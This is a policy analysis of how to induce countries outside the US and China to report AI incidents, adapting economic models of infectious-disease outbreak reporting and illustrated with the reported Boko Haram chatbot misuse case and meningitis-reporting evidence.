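# Inducing non-frontier states to report incidents involving deployed or open-weight AI models

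## How dangerous AI incidents arise outside the countries that lead AI development

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models, but people use those models almost everywhere, so an incident can begin in a country that did not develop the model involved. That country's government may be the first to learn of the incident, but it may prefer to keep quiet because reporting it to other states risks a loss of trade, investment or access to technology (a reporting penalty). One possible remedy is a bargain in which governments that report early receive computing power, access to advanced models or outside help. Researchers have written little about such a bargain for AI, and the case for it rests on a small amount of AI evidence, a good deal of analogy with disease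 reporting, and untested reasoning.

In northeast Nigeria, for example, former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram have described using AI for help with weapons, for tactical planning, for keeping operations secret and for reviewing attacks. Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from both of the movement's rival factions for a study that the University of Cambridge published on 10 July 2026. The tools the former members named included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both factions had set up units to question the models and turn the answers into advice for commanders. Foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, had trained selected members, and one session drew around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters.

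Juelich acknowledges that the study relies on testimony from former members of the group and does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities. Juelich also does not claim that AI made possible any attack that could not have happened otherwise. But the former members repeatedly described practical gains, including stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Most analysts had not known about such gains. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) explained that experts had worked mostly from traces such groups leave online, and had assumed until recently that the groups used AI mainly for propaganda.

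No government appears to have publicly warned that Boko Haram was using AI chatbots. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that one former commander dated a training session to 2023 or 2024, and that the group was still using the tools in mid-2025. The public learned of this in July 2026, from an academic who had spent almost a decade building the trust needed for such interviews. Nothing in the press coverage indicates an earlier alert from Nigeria, the United States or anyone else, though intelligence services may have known more than they published.

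The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Even its entry on the case, *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press articles. The entry attributes deaths and successful attacks directly to the use of AI, which is a stronger claim than any Juelich makes.

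### Frontier and non-frontier states

A frontier state is a country that hosts developers of the most capable AI models, today mainly the United States and China. Every other country is a non-frontier state. AI chips are also largely concentrated in these two countries. Of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022, the United States has 72% and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. All other countries together have less than a fifth.

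Non-frontier states differ widely. The Netherlands is rich, applies EU law and is home to ASML, which makes machines that advanced chipmakers depend on. India has an enormous engineering workforce, its own model developers and a market that foreign AI companies badly want to enter. Brazil has a large digital economy and established regulators, but its firms rely heavily on foreign models. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but it has far fewer specialists and far less computing power than the other three. An offer that would persuade Kenya to report incidents might have no effect on the Netherlands, which also has reporting obligations within the EU that the others do not share.

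### Four routes to an incident

Designers of a reporting arrangement can usefully distinguish cases by who controls the model and who could switch it off. Both depend on how the model reached its user. The people who can see that something has gone wrong are often not the ones who control the model or could switch it off.

Boko Haram used foreign hosted models, which users reach over the internet while the developer or a cloud company runs them and keeps the logs. The interviewees' accounts fit this pattern, since the factions' AI units managed accounts and paid subscriptions. The company running a hosted model can refuse requests or cut off users. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that when it detects misuse, it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. The government of the company's home country can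 press it to act. Nigeria's government can ask the company to act, or it can block the whole service on Nigerian networks, which would also cut off millions of ordinary users. A determined user can still try another provider, and Juelich thinks society is only as safe as the weakest company.

A local firm can also run a model itself if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and change it. Developers have commercial reasons to publish weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, pointed out that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model and spread it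 well beyond Moonshot's own machines. If a Kenyan bank hosted a copy that started to do serious damage, Moonshot could not turn it off. The Kenyan government could order the bank to do so, because the bank has an address, a licence and managers who answer to a Kenyan court. A non-frontier government therefore has more direct power over a locally hosted model than over a chatbot run from California.

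A government has much less power over a model running on servers rented abroad than over one running on machines within its borders. Someone in São Paulo can rent machines in a Virginia data centre, load an open-weight model and run it from a laptop. The renter controls the model. The cloud company can shut down the machines but may know little about what its customer is running. Brazilian police would have to find the company and then persuade it, or the government with authority over it, to act. This is probably the usual arrangement for people in non-frontier states who want to run the largest open-weight models, although that is an inference from where the chips are, and no one has counted.

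The hardest copies to stop are those that someone has fine-tuned and keeps on private hardware. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which can add abilities or remove the developer's safeguards. No company can cut off this user's access to the model, but the user can stop it, as can the police if they find the machine. The necessary equipment is also getting easier to obtain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 analysis showing that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

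Incidents can combine these routes. A group might fine-tune a model in its own country and then run many copies on rented servers in two others. Three governments would then each have part of the power to stop it, and possibly none would know all the facts.

### Why open weights matter now

The best downloadable models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so a government cannot treat private copies as a problem for later. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap in days, using a single index built from many benchmark tests. It takes an open-weight model's score and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177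 days behind.

The gap varies by release and grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Earlier flagship releases ranged from 71 days behind for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind what the leading companies have internally.

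General scores are only a rough guide to danger, but hacking ability has been measured better. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, ranked models on an Epoch AI index of cyber skills. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind. It performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only as well as a closed model from November 2025 on longer exercises. AISI's earlier internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months.

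The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is steadily closing. On general capabilities, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. The cyber estimates are hard to compare because they come from different tests of different models. Half a year is a reasonable working figure for cyber skills, but it is too rough to base a treaty on.

Downloadable models trail the best closed models by about half a year, which is a short time when capabilities advance in jumps. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had observed since it began testing, and international warnings followed. With a lag of six or seven months, downloadable models would gain similar abilities in October or November. A test from that period partly supports this rough estimate. In late October,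 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six versions. Each attack cost about $1,000. Bogaart and colleagues stress that this was a controlled test, but a criminal group in a country with no AI industry could afford that price.

Open models also help defenders. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Critics reply that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both arguments appear in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. They matter for poorer states, which may depend on open models for defence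 while their hospitals are among the slowest to install security patches.

### Who must report under existing rules

Several sets of rules already deal with AI incidents. Most of the binding duties fall on companies.

| Instrument | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Authorities of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
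| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody is under a duty; it is a voluntary format | Whichever body adopts it | None |
| Proposed US-China channel | The two governments, if they agree to it | Each other | Not settled |

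Article 73 probably would not require a report in the Boko Haram case. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those with listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, or those in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not normally qualify, although Article 55 of the same Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The attacks also occurred outside the EU, so Article 73 designates no authority to receive a report about them. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so the duties in force may differ from those described here.

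The one duty that Article 73 of the EU AI Act places on governments is that national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. This comes closer than anything else in AI law to requiring the state where an incident occurs to warn others. But it binds only EU members such as the Netherlands, not India, Brazil or Kenya. It also depends in practice on a company filing the first report, and someone running a private fine-tuned copy of a model for criminal purposes will not file one.

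California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs exceed. These developers must report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law ties catastrophic risk to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model plays a particular part, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Advice on conventional explosives would probably fall outside that definition. Members of the public can also send reports to the state's emergency office, but the law does not require them to, and it places no duty on foreign governments.

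The OECD's February 2025 framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, including what happened, what harm followed and what kind of AI system was involved. Seven of the criteria are mandatory for a complete report. If Kenya and the Netherlands both used the framework, other countries could compare their reports. But governments are not required to file reports under it.

The proposed channel between Washington and Beijing would connect the two governments with authority over most of the leading developers. They held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Chow reported growing calls in July 2026 for their next talks to address misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups. Nigeria could not send warnings through a two-party channel, or expect to receive them, unless the two governments gave it access. American domestic policy also has a gap. The Next Web reported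 that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but so far does not cover open ones.

Two instruments outside this list come closer to imposing a duty on states. UN Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted after the September 2001 attacks, requires all countries to take steps to prevent terrorist acts, including warning other states early. On a broad reading, that covers a government that learns terrorists are using AI to plan attacks. It would not cover an accident, an ordinary criminal's private model or a system that has escaped its operator's control. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, provides for its parties to exchange information about AI's serious effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law "as appropriate", so each government decides what to share and when.

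None of the AI-specific instruments discussed here obliges a state outside the EU to warn others about an AI incident on its territory, so any arrangement with such states would have to start with their consent.

### What an early report would let others do

If a defector had told Nigerian officers about the chatbot training in 2024, and Nigeria had passed this on within a few weeks, the companies could have searched their logs for accounts that fitted the description, closed them and looked for the same pattern of use in other countries. Governments facing other Islamic State affiliates could have asked defectors from those groups about similar training, since Juelich's findings suggest that armed groups are sharing knowledge of AI through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills and drone knowledge. Developers could have tested their next models against organised, trained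 and persistent users, as Juelich now asks them to do.

An open-weight model has no user accounts to close, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, but an early report would still help. If attackers in one country are using a model to break into a particular kind of hospital software, the software's maker can quickly release a fix, and hospitals elsewhere can disconnect the affected machines. Cloud companies can check whether customers are running the same attack from rented servers.

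Reports of misuse also become less useful as open models catch up with closed ones. If recent gaps hold, a private user may be able to repeat a misuse of a leading hosted model on a downloaded one about three to seven months later. A report in the first weeks gives defenders most of that time to prepare, while the company that runs the hosted model can still cut off the users it knows about. Nobody has measured how much harm such a head start would prevent.

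An incomplete report can also be worth sending. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies may see suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports and researchers may learn things from interviews, but that there is currently no safe way to combine this information. Hersman proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives would share what they know. The proposal does not cover how a government like Nigeria's, which is closest to the people with first-hand knowledge, would take part.

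## Working out whether help outweighs the cost of reporting

An early warning mostly benefits other countries, while the country that sends it bears the reporting penalty. Outside the leading AI countries, the law does little to change this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists only scattered reporting rules, such as Brazil's 72-hour deadline for reporting adverse events involving generative AI in the courts. A government that discovers an incident will therefore usually tell other states only if it expects to gain more than it loses.

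*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) presents a simple model of the same choice for disease. One of its examples is Peru, which reported a cholera outbreak in 1991. Its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food, and Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work.

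### The reporting condition

The model has five steps.

1. The government chooses how much to spend on looking for outbreaks.
2. An outbreak, meaning a small local cluster of cases, either occurs or does not.
3. If there is an outbreak, the government's surveillance finds it with a probability that rises with spending, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
4. A government that has found an outbreak decides whether to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). If it does, WHO sends medical help and other countries restrict trade and travel.
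5. The outbreak either dies down or becomes a national epidemic, which no government can hide. The country's own medical resources and any outside help both make an epidemic less likely.

At step 4 the government compares two expected losses. If it stays silent, it relies on its own resources, m, and faces an epidemic with probability p(m). An epidemic would cost it E, so its expected loss is p(m) × E. If it reports, it suffers the penalty S0 for certain, but outside help, c, lowers the chance of an epidemic to p(m+c). Its expected loss is then S0 + p(m+c) × E. The government reports if this is no larger than the loss from silence, which gives the condition

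S0 ≤ [p(m) − p(m+c)] × E

The right-hand side is the value of the help, which is the reduction in the chance of an epidemic multiplied by the cost of having one. Past spending on surveillance does not matter at this point, because that money is gone whether or not the government reports.

E is the cost as the government sees it, which can be well below the cost to its people. Laxminarayan and Malani define it as

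E = β × [(1 − α) × y + S1]

Here y is the harm an epidemic would do to the population, and α measures the government's indifference to that harm, from 0 (it counts all the harm) to 1 (it counts none). S1 is the trade and travel the country would lose once the epidemic became visible. The discount factor β, which is below 1, shrinks the whole sum because these losses come later than the penalty for reporting. Since α applies only to y, even a government completely indifferent to that harm has some reason to avoid an epidemic, because it would lose trade.

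There is some evidence that governments weigh help against the cost of reporting. *Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) used data from 1996 to 2014 and found signs that unwillingness, as well as weak capacity, contributes to late outbreak reports. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) found that African countries' reports of meningitis fell when reporting carried a penalty and rose with the supply of vaccine.

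### Applying the condition to AI

Nobody has tested the condition on AI incidents, but each term has a fairly natural counterpart.

| Term | Disease outbreak | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Trade and travel lost because of the report | The reporting penalty, for example if investors leave or a foreign AI company suspends its service |
| m | The country's own doctors, drugs and laboratories | Its own security engineers, and its legal power over firms and machines within its borders |
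| c | Medical help from WHO | Containment help, meaning outside assistance after a report, such as a cloud company shutting down rented machines |
| p | Chance that a local outbreak becomes an epidemic | Chance that a limited incident spreads, for example from one hospital to a whole health system |
| E | Cost to the government of an epidemic | Cost to the government of the wider incident |

The model concerns a warning sent while most of the harm is still avoidable, but many definitions of an AI incident require harm to have happened already. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD and the EU AI Act both define incidents by actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near misses. If a reporting arrangement required actual harm, a government might have nothing to report until the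 incident had spread, when help would achieve much less.

Laxminarayan and Malani also assume that an epidemic always becomes public. A large AI incident might stay secret, or become public without AI's role being known. Boko Haram's attacks, for example, were in the news long before its chatbot training was. If AI's role in an incident may never become known, the government can expect a smaller S1, which lowers E and makes silence more attractive.

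### A worked example

Suppose a non-frontier government finds that criminals are using a fine-tuned open-weight model to break into hospital networks, so far in one city. The figures here are invented. If only the government's own engineers respond, the chance of national spread is 0.5. Spread would do $1 billion of harm to the public, which the government counts at half value, and cost $125 million in lost trade and investment. The government discounts the total by a fifth because these losses would come later, perhaps after an election. E is therefore 0.8 × ($500 million + $125 million), or $500 million. The reporting penalty is $40 million.

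If strong outside help would cut the chance of spread from 0.5 to 0.3, it is worth 0.2 × $500 million, or $100 million, to the government. That exceeds the $40 million cost of reporting, so the government reports without extra payment. If weak help would cut the chance only to 0.47, it is worth $15 million, and the government stays silent unless someone adds a grant of at least $25 million or something else it values as highly.

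The result depends heavily on how much weight the government gives to harm to the public. If it ignored that harm, E would fall to $100 million, and even strong help would be worth only $20 million to it, half the penalty.

The last three rows of the table below extend the example to situations that matter for AI. Their figures are illustrative and do not come from the disease papers.

| Situation | Value of help ($ million) | Penalty added by reporting ($ million) | Smallest grant needed ($ million) |
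|---|---|---|---|
| Strong help | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Weak help | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Weak help, 30% chance that outsiders expose the incident | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Strong help, only 30% of alarms true | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Strong help, most victims abroad | 10 | 40 | 30 |

The risk of exposure lowers the grant needed to induce a report, because a government that stays silent may be penalized anyway. With a 30% chance that a journalist, company or foreign agency reveals the incident, a silent government already expects to lose $12 million, so reporting adds only $28 million to its expected loss. This assumes that an exposed government loses the same $40 million and gets no help. If outsiders would help it even after exposure, it has less to gain from reporting and would need a grant of $17.5 million instead of $13 million.

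False alarms make a government less likely to report. Outside help is wasted when there is no incident to contain, so if only 30% of alarms are true, strong help is worth $30 million on average instead of $100 million. The government then stays silent because the help is worth less than the penalty for reporting.

The last row covers a government whose country is the source of an incident but not its main victim. If most of the harm would fall abroad, E might be only $50 million, and even strong help would save the government just $10 million. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), a revision of the original paper under the same title, models this gap by having the source country count deaths among its own residents while WHO counts deaths everywhere. For AI, a grant probably makes most sense in this case. If the other $450 million of harm would fall on foreign countries, strong help would save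 them $90 million on average, three times the grant needed to obtain the report.

### Paying a country to look

A government can only report what it has found, and one that does not want to report has less reason to look. In the model, a government that intends to report spends money on surveillance until

p0 × q′(θ) × {[p(0) − p(m+c)] × E − S0} = 1

Here θ is the government's spending on surveillance, p0 is the chance of an outbreak, q′(θ) is the extra chance of finding one that another dollar would buy, and p(0) is the chance of an epidemic if nobody notices or responds to the outbreak. The government stops adding money when another dollar of surveillance would bring only a dollar of expected benefit. Anything that makes reporting more attractive therefore also makes more surveillance worthwhile.

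In the model, outside money for surveillance mostly replaces the government's own spending. If a country would have spent $3 million and receives $2 million, it cuts its own budget to $1 million and the total stays at $3 million. The total rises only if the subsidy is larger than what the country would have spent without it. A subsidy without conditions also doesn't affect whether the government reports an incident, because it makes that decision after finding one.

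Outside money fully displaces domestic money only if the two do exactly the same job. Malani and Laxminarayan drop that assumption in the 2007 revision, treating the two as separate inputs that may substitute for or complement each other. A subsidy might displace less domestic spending if it provides something a government cannot buy for itself, such as access to a foreign company's logs.

WHO could instead tie the money to an audit, for example by sending its own staff to do the laboratory work, so that it learned whatever the surveillance found. But an audit gives a government that would rather hide an outbreak less reason to look for one. In the hospital example with weak help, say the chance of spread is 0.6 if nobody notices the break-ins. Finding them and keeping quiet lowers the chance to 0.5, which is worth $50 million to the government. Finding them under an audit lowers it to 0.47,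 worth $65 million, but also triggers the $40 million penalty, so the government gains only $25 million, half as much as without the audit. It may well accept the subsidy, cut its own spending and look less hard.

Laxminarayan and Malani call the overall effect on epidemics the big unknown. In the example, if the government found 60% of incidents and hid them all before the audit, the audit makes spread less likely only if the government still finds at least 46%. The audit does give other countries information that a concealing government would not have shared.

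Countries tend to invest less in looking for diseases that spread very fast or very slowly, because finding them brings less benefit (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2009, *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*). Greater capacity to control outbreaks widens the range of diseases worth looking for. By this reasoning, looking for automated attacks that do their damage within hours would bring little benefit unless help could arrive almost at once.

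### False alarms and better detection

The basic model has no false alarms. When Laxminarayan and Malani add them, they find two opposing effects. Help becomes less valuable, as in the hospital example, but other countries know that some reports are mistaken and may not punish every one. If they imposed the $40 million penalty on only 30% of reports, the expected penalty would be $12 million, less than the $30 million that strong help is worth, so the government would report. It would stay silent only if other countries punished more than three-quarters of reports.

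Other countries can be quick to punish a country with an outbreak. The 1994 plague outbreak in Surat, India, caused 52 suspected deaths. India lost at least $420 million in exports and more than $2 billion overall, even though WHO had asked countries not to restrict trade or travel. *On SARS Type Economic Effects during Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Brahmbhatt and Dutta, 2008) says that poor testing had inflated case numbers, which contributed to the panic and the excessive restrictions.

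When incidents are rare, the share of alarms that are true can easily be as low as 30%. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of an incident in a given period, its monitors catch 80% of real incidents, and they raise a false alarm in 10% of periods without one. About 30% of its alarms will be true. Even if the monitors caught every real incident, the share would rise only to about 34%, which is still too low for the government to report if others punish every alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% instead would raise the share to about 68%. Strong help would then be worth $68 million, and the government would report. This fits Laxminarayan and Malani's complaint that health agencies focus on catching more cases and neglect false positives.

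The definition of an incident matters for the same reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends starting with a narrow definition of reportable events, because overly broad criteria in other fields have risked producing so many unimportant reports that important ones are missed.

Better detection can also discourage reporting. Malani and Laxminarayan observe that when tests improve, other countries trust reports more and so punish reporting countries harder, while they worry less about countries that report nothing. Both changes make reporting less attractive relative to silence. In the hospital example, the improvement that raised the value of help to $68 million would not induce reporting if it also pushed the penalty above $68 million. They stress that this is only a possibility. The journal version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani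 and Laxminarayan, 2011), keeps the cautious wording that better technology "may not promote" disclosure.

### Suspicion, rumours and punishment

Countries sometimes lose trade before they report anything. French poultry consumption, for instance, fell by 20% in 2006 before anyone had found bird flu in France. Laxminarayan and Malani call such losses preemptive sanctions and find that they encourage reporting. If λ is the probability that outsiders assign to a hidden outbreak, and they impose the usual penalty with that probability, the condition becomes

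S0 × (1 − λ) ≤ [p(m) − p(m+c)] × E

The 30% chance of exposure in the hospital example works the same way, but suspicion alone would rarely be that strong. If a country has a 5% chance of an incident, detects 80% of incidents and normally reports what it finds, there is only about a 1% chance of an undetected incident when it reports nothing. A large effect on reporting would need actual leaks or a reputation for concealment.

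Experience with WHO suggests that the threat of exposure changes governments' behaviour. Before a reform agreed in 2005, WHO could not publish news of an outbreak unless the affected government confirmed it. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) studied WHO's outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and found that, after the reform, notices increased for countries politically distant from the United States, relative to countries closer to it. The result held when Ge removed notices that showed no sign of the government's cooperation. Political distance from China or Russia made no such difference.

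Ge argues that countries with close ties to the major Western economies already expected generous help and mild restrictions, so they had reason to report without any threat. Other countries began reporting because hiding no longer protected them. They still faced harsh restrictions and received little help, so a threat of exposure can get a country to report while leaving it worse off.

Rumours are a cheap but unreliable way to expose unreported outbreaks. During the bird flu outbreak of early 2004, WHO's Western Pacific office followed up 40 rumours in 38 days, and only nine were true. Samaan, Patel and colleagues (2005) report in *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* that confirming a true rumour took 2.7 days on average and dismissing a false one took 9.3. Laxminarayan and Malani see a possible benefit even in false rumours, because these raise suspicion of silent countries and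 may push them to invite inspectors. But an innocent country could lose trade until the rumour is dismissed. Malani and Laxminarayan's 2007 revision makes the milder claim that better rumours probably discourage reporting less than better tests do, though they could not confirm this quantitatively.

An AI incident is more likely to come to light if it involves a hosted model, because the company's logs may reveal the misuse. Governments can most safely hide incidents that involve private fine-tuned copies, and these are also the incidents outsiders most need reported.

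Suspicion can also lead safer countries to ask for an audit. Suppose four countries have outbreak risks of 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. Outsiders who know only the 30% average impose an expected penalty of $12 million on each. If inspectors could vouch for a country whenever it had no outbreak, the country at 10% would expect to lose only $4 million, and the country at 20% would also gain. Once both accept audits, the average risk among the other two is 45% and their expected penalty rises to $18 million, so the country at 40% also accepts and only the riskiest country still refuses.

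This version assumes that inspectors never miss an outbreak. An AI inspector could perhaps check the records of a country's cloud companies, but could not certify that nobody there was misusing a private copy of a model.

Punishing concealment directly is difficult. In the weak-help example, a $50 million fine for being caught hiding an incident would be just enough to make a government report it. But outsiders can prove concealment only after the incident has spread, when the country is already suffering and may have little left to lose. Laxminarayan and Malani suggest offering development aid in advance, which donors could withdraw from a country that hid an outbreak. The AI equivalent would be a standing benefit that a state receives for belonging to the arrangement, whether or not it has an incident. This would be expensive, because donors would have to pay countries that never had an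 incident and could not pay low-risk countries less, since every country must have enough to lose. Donors might also be reluctant to cut off aid during an emergency.

### Why frontier states are different

The condition usually fails for a frontier state, which has much to lose from reporting and little to gain from outside help. If the United States or China reported an incident involving one of its own companies' models, the report could damage that company's business, reveal capabilities to a rival and invite foreign restrictions on a whole industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that no amount of persuasion is likely to make developers share near misses that could hurt their reputation. Foreign help would also add little, because the government can already call on the engineers who built the model and the company that holds the logs. Even if spread would cost the state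 $5 billion, help that cut the chance of spread by half a percentage point would be worth only $25 million. Kenya has far fewer specialists and no leading AI company to protect, so the same help could reduce its risk much more, and a modest grant might cover the rest of the penalty for reporting. The Netherlands has more capacity of its own and would gain less from help, while India is closer to the frontier case because it wants to protect its own model developers. This contrast is inferred from the cost-benefit model, since nobody has measured these penalties or benefits for AI.

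### What the model omits

The model treats each outbreak as a single encounter. Malani and Laxminarayan note that a threat to withhold help is then not credible, because once a country has reported an outbreak, WHO wants to contain it. But governments deal with one another for decades, and a donor that expects to face the same choice again may carry out a threat to protect its reputation. A government that reports honestly may also earn milder treatment next time. The 2007 paper lists repeated dealings, and the possibility that a country expecting help will take fewer precautions, among the extensions to explore before drawing serious policy conclusions.

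A real government can also put off the decision. Brahmbhatt and Dutta describe an incentive to "wait and see", since many outbreaks fade without any announcement and a premature one can do harm. In 1976 the US government responded openly and energetically to a swine flu outbreak, but no pandemic came, and the vaccination programme caused medical complications and some deaths. Governments would have the same incentive to wait when an AI incident might stop by itself.

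Pride and secrecy can make outside help unwelcome even when it would work. A government may see asking for American or Chinese engineers as admitting that it cannot manage its own affairs. A report might also expose an informant who told the government about the incident, and foreign investigators might find other things it wanted to hide. In the model, c can only be a benefit, so these drawbacks would have to be included in the reporting penalty, where they are difficult to quantify.

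The model also treats the government as one decision-maker, although the official who first sees the evidence may have different interests from the treasury. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, who are trained to investigate outbreaks. Of these, 43% said fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on reporting, 39% said the same of pressure not to report, and 36% said it of fear of economic damage, the main cost in the model. The most common complaint, at 50%, was a lack of staff. The sample was small and self-selected.

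One interviewee described a province that blocked a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because the head of the provincial hospital would have been in trouble. A grant to the national government would not have helped that person. In the same survey, 45% of respondents thought that rewarding or reimbursing the people who report would have a high impact, while 20% thought so of punishing those who fail to report.

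## What disease reporting shows about rewarding early warning

Between 1988 and 1996, African governments first gained a reason to hide meningitis and then a reason to report it. Laxminarayan and colleagues studied how 54 countries responded to these two changes. Their study is the closest thing to a test of the bargain considered here, although it concerns a disease rather than AI.

### A penalty and a reward for reporting meningitis

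The penalty came from Saudi Arabia, where meningitis broke out in 1987 during the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. From 1988, the Saudi government required all pilgrims to be vaccinated against the disease. The vaccine cost $55, which many travellers from affected countries could not afford. Officials did not enforce the rule strictly, but they reportedly focused on pilgrims from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases therefore risked making the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

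After a large epidemic in 1996, WHO formed a group that rewarded reporting with subsidised vaccine. Any country could get the vaccine by showing that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold. Countries that did not report got nothing from the scheme, which had supplied close to 30 million doses by the time of the study.

Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether each country reported any meningitis cases to WHO each year, then measured yearly changes in the share of countries reporting. They compared the years before the Saudi rule (1980–87), under the rule alone (1989–95), and after the vaccine scheme began (1997–2002). They gave each country its own baseline (country fixed effects) so that lasting differences between countries could not explain the results. They used measles as the control because neither policy concerned it. A general rise or fall in the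 quality of health reporting should have appeared in the measles figures too.

| Yearly change in the share of countries reporting, relative to 1980–87 | Under the Saudi rule | Under the vaccine scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 points | +6.2 points |
| Measles | −1.6 points (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Meningitis, relative to measles | −3.4 points | +6.6 points |

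A fall of 5 percentage points in each of the seven penalty years would mean that about 19 of the 54 countries stopped reporting, and a rise of 6.2 points in each of six years would mean that about 20 resumed. The Saudi rule was still in place when reporting recovered, so the vaccine seems to have offset the penalty.

The evidence for the reward's effect is stronger than the evidence for the penalty's. Once measles is taken into account, the decline under the Saudi rule is significant only at the 10% level, while the rise under the vaccine scheme is significant well below the 1% level. As expected, the rule's estimated effect was larger in countries where Muslims made up more than 1% of the population, but only about six countries had a smaller share.

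The response differed sharply between countries inside and outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of epidemics. From 1966 to 1979, belt countries had reported about 1,400 cases a year on average, compared with 300 elsewhere. Under the Saudi rule, the number of reporting countries fell steeply outside the belt and much less inside it. After 1996, the number outside the belt rose sharply. The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly under the rule, which suggests that the countries that stopped reporting had few cases.

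Laxminarayan and colleagues attribute this to credibility. Saudi officials would not have believed a country in the meningitis belt that claimed to have no cases, but a country with only a few cases could plausibly say nothing. If AI reporting works the same way, a reward would change behaviour most in countries where outsiders do not expect incidents, because silence there arouses no suspicion.

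### How much weight the study can bear

The study is observational, and Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that it cannot prove cause. The most serious rival explanation is that WHO standardised meningitis reporting when it set up the vaccine scheme, and clearer procedures alone could have raised reporting. The team replies that better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, where the rise was smaller, and should have affected the number of cases reported more than whether a country reported at all. This is reasonable but not decisive, because a country with no previous routine for reporting meningitis might benefit most from getting one.

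The paper also considers whether vaccination changed the number of outbreaks rather than how readily countries reported them. If the Saudi rule had prevented outbreaks, the countries with the most cases should have stopped reporting too, and they mostly did not. If the vaccine scheme had prevented them, reports should have fallen after 1996.

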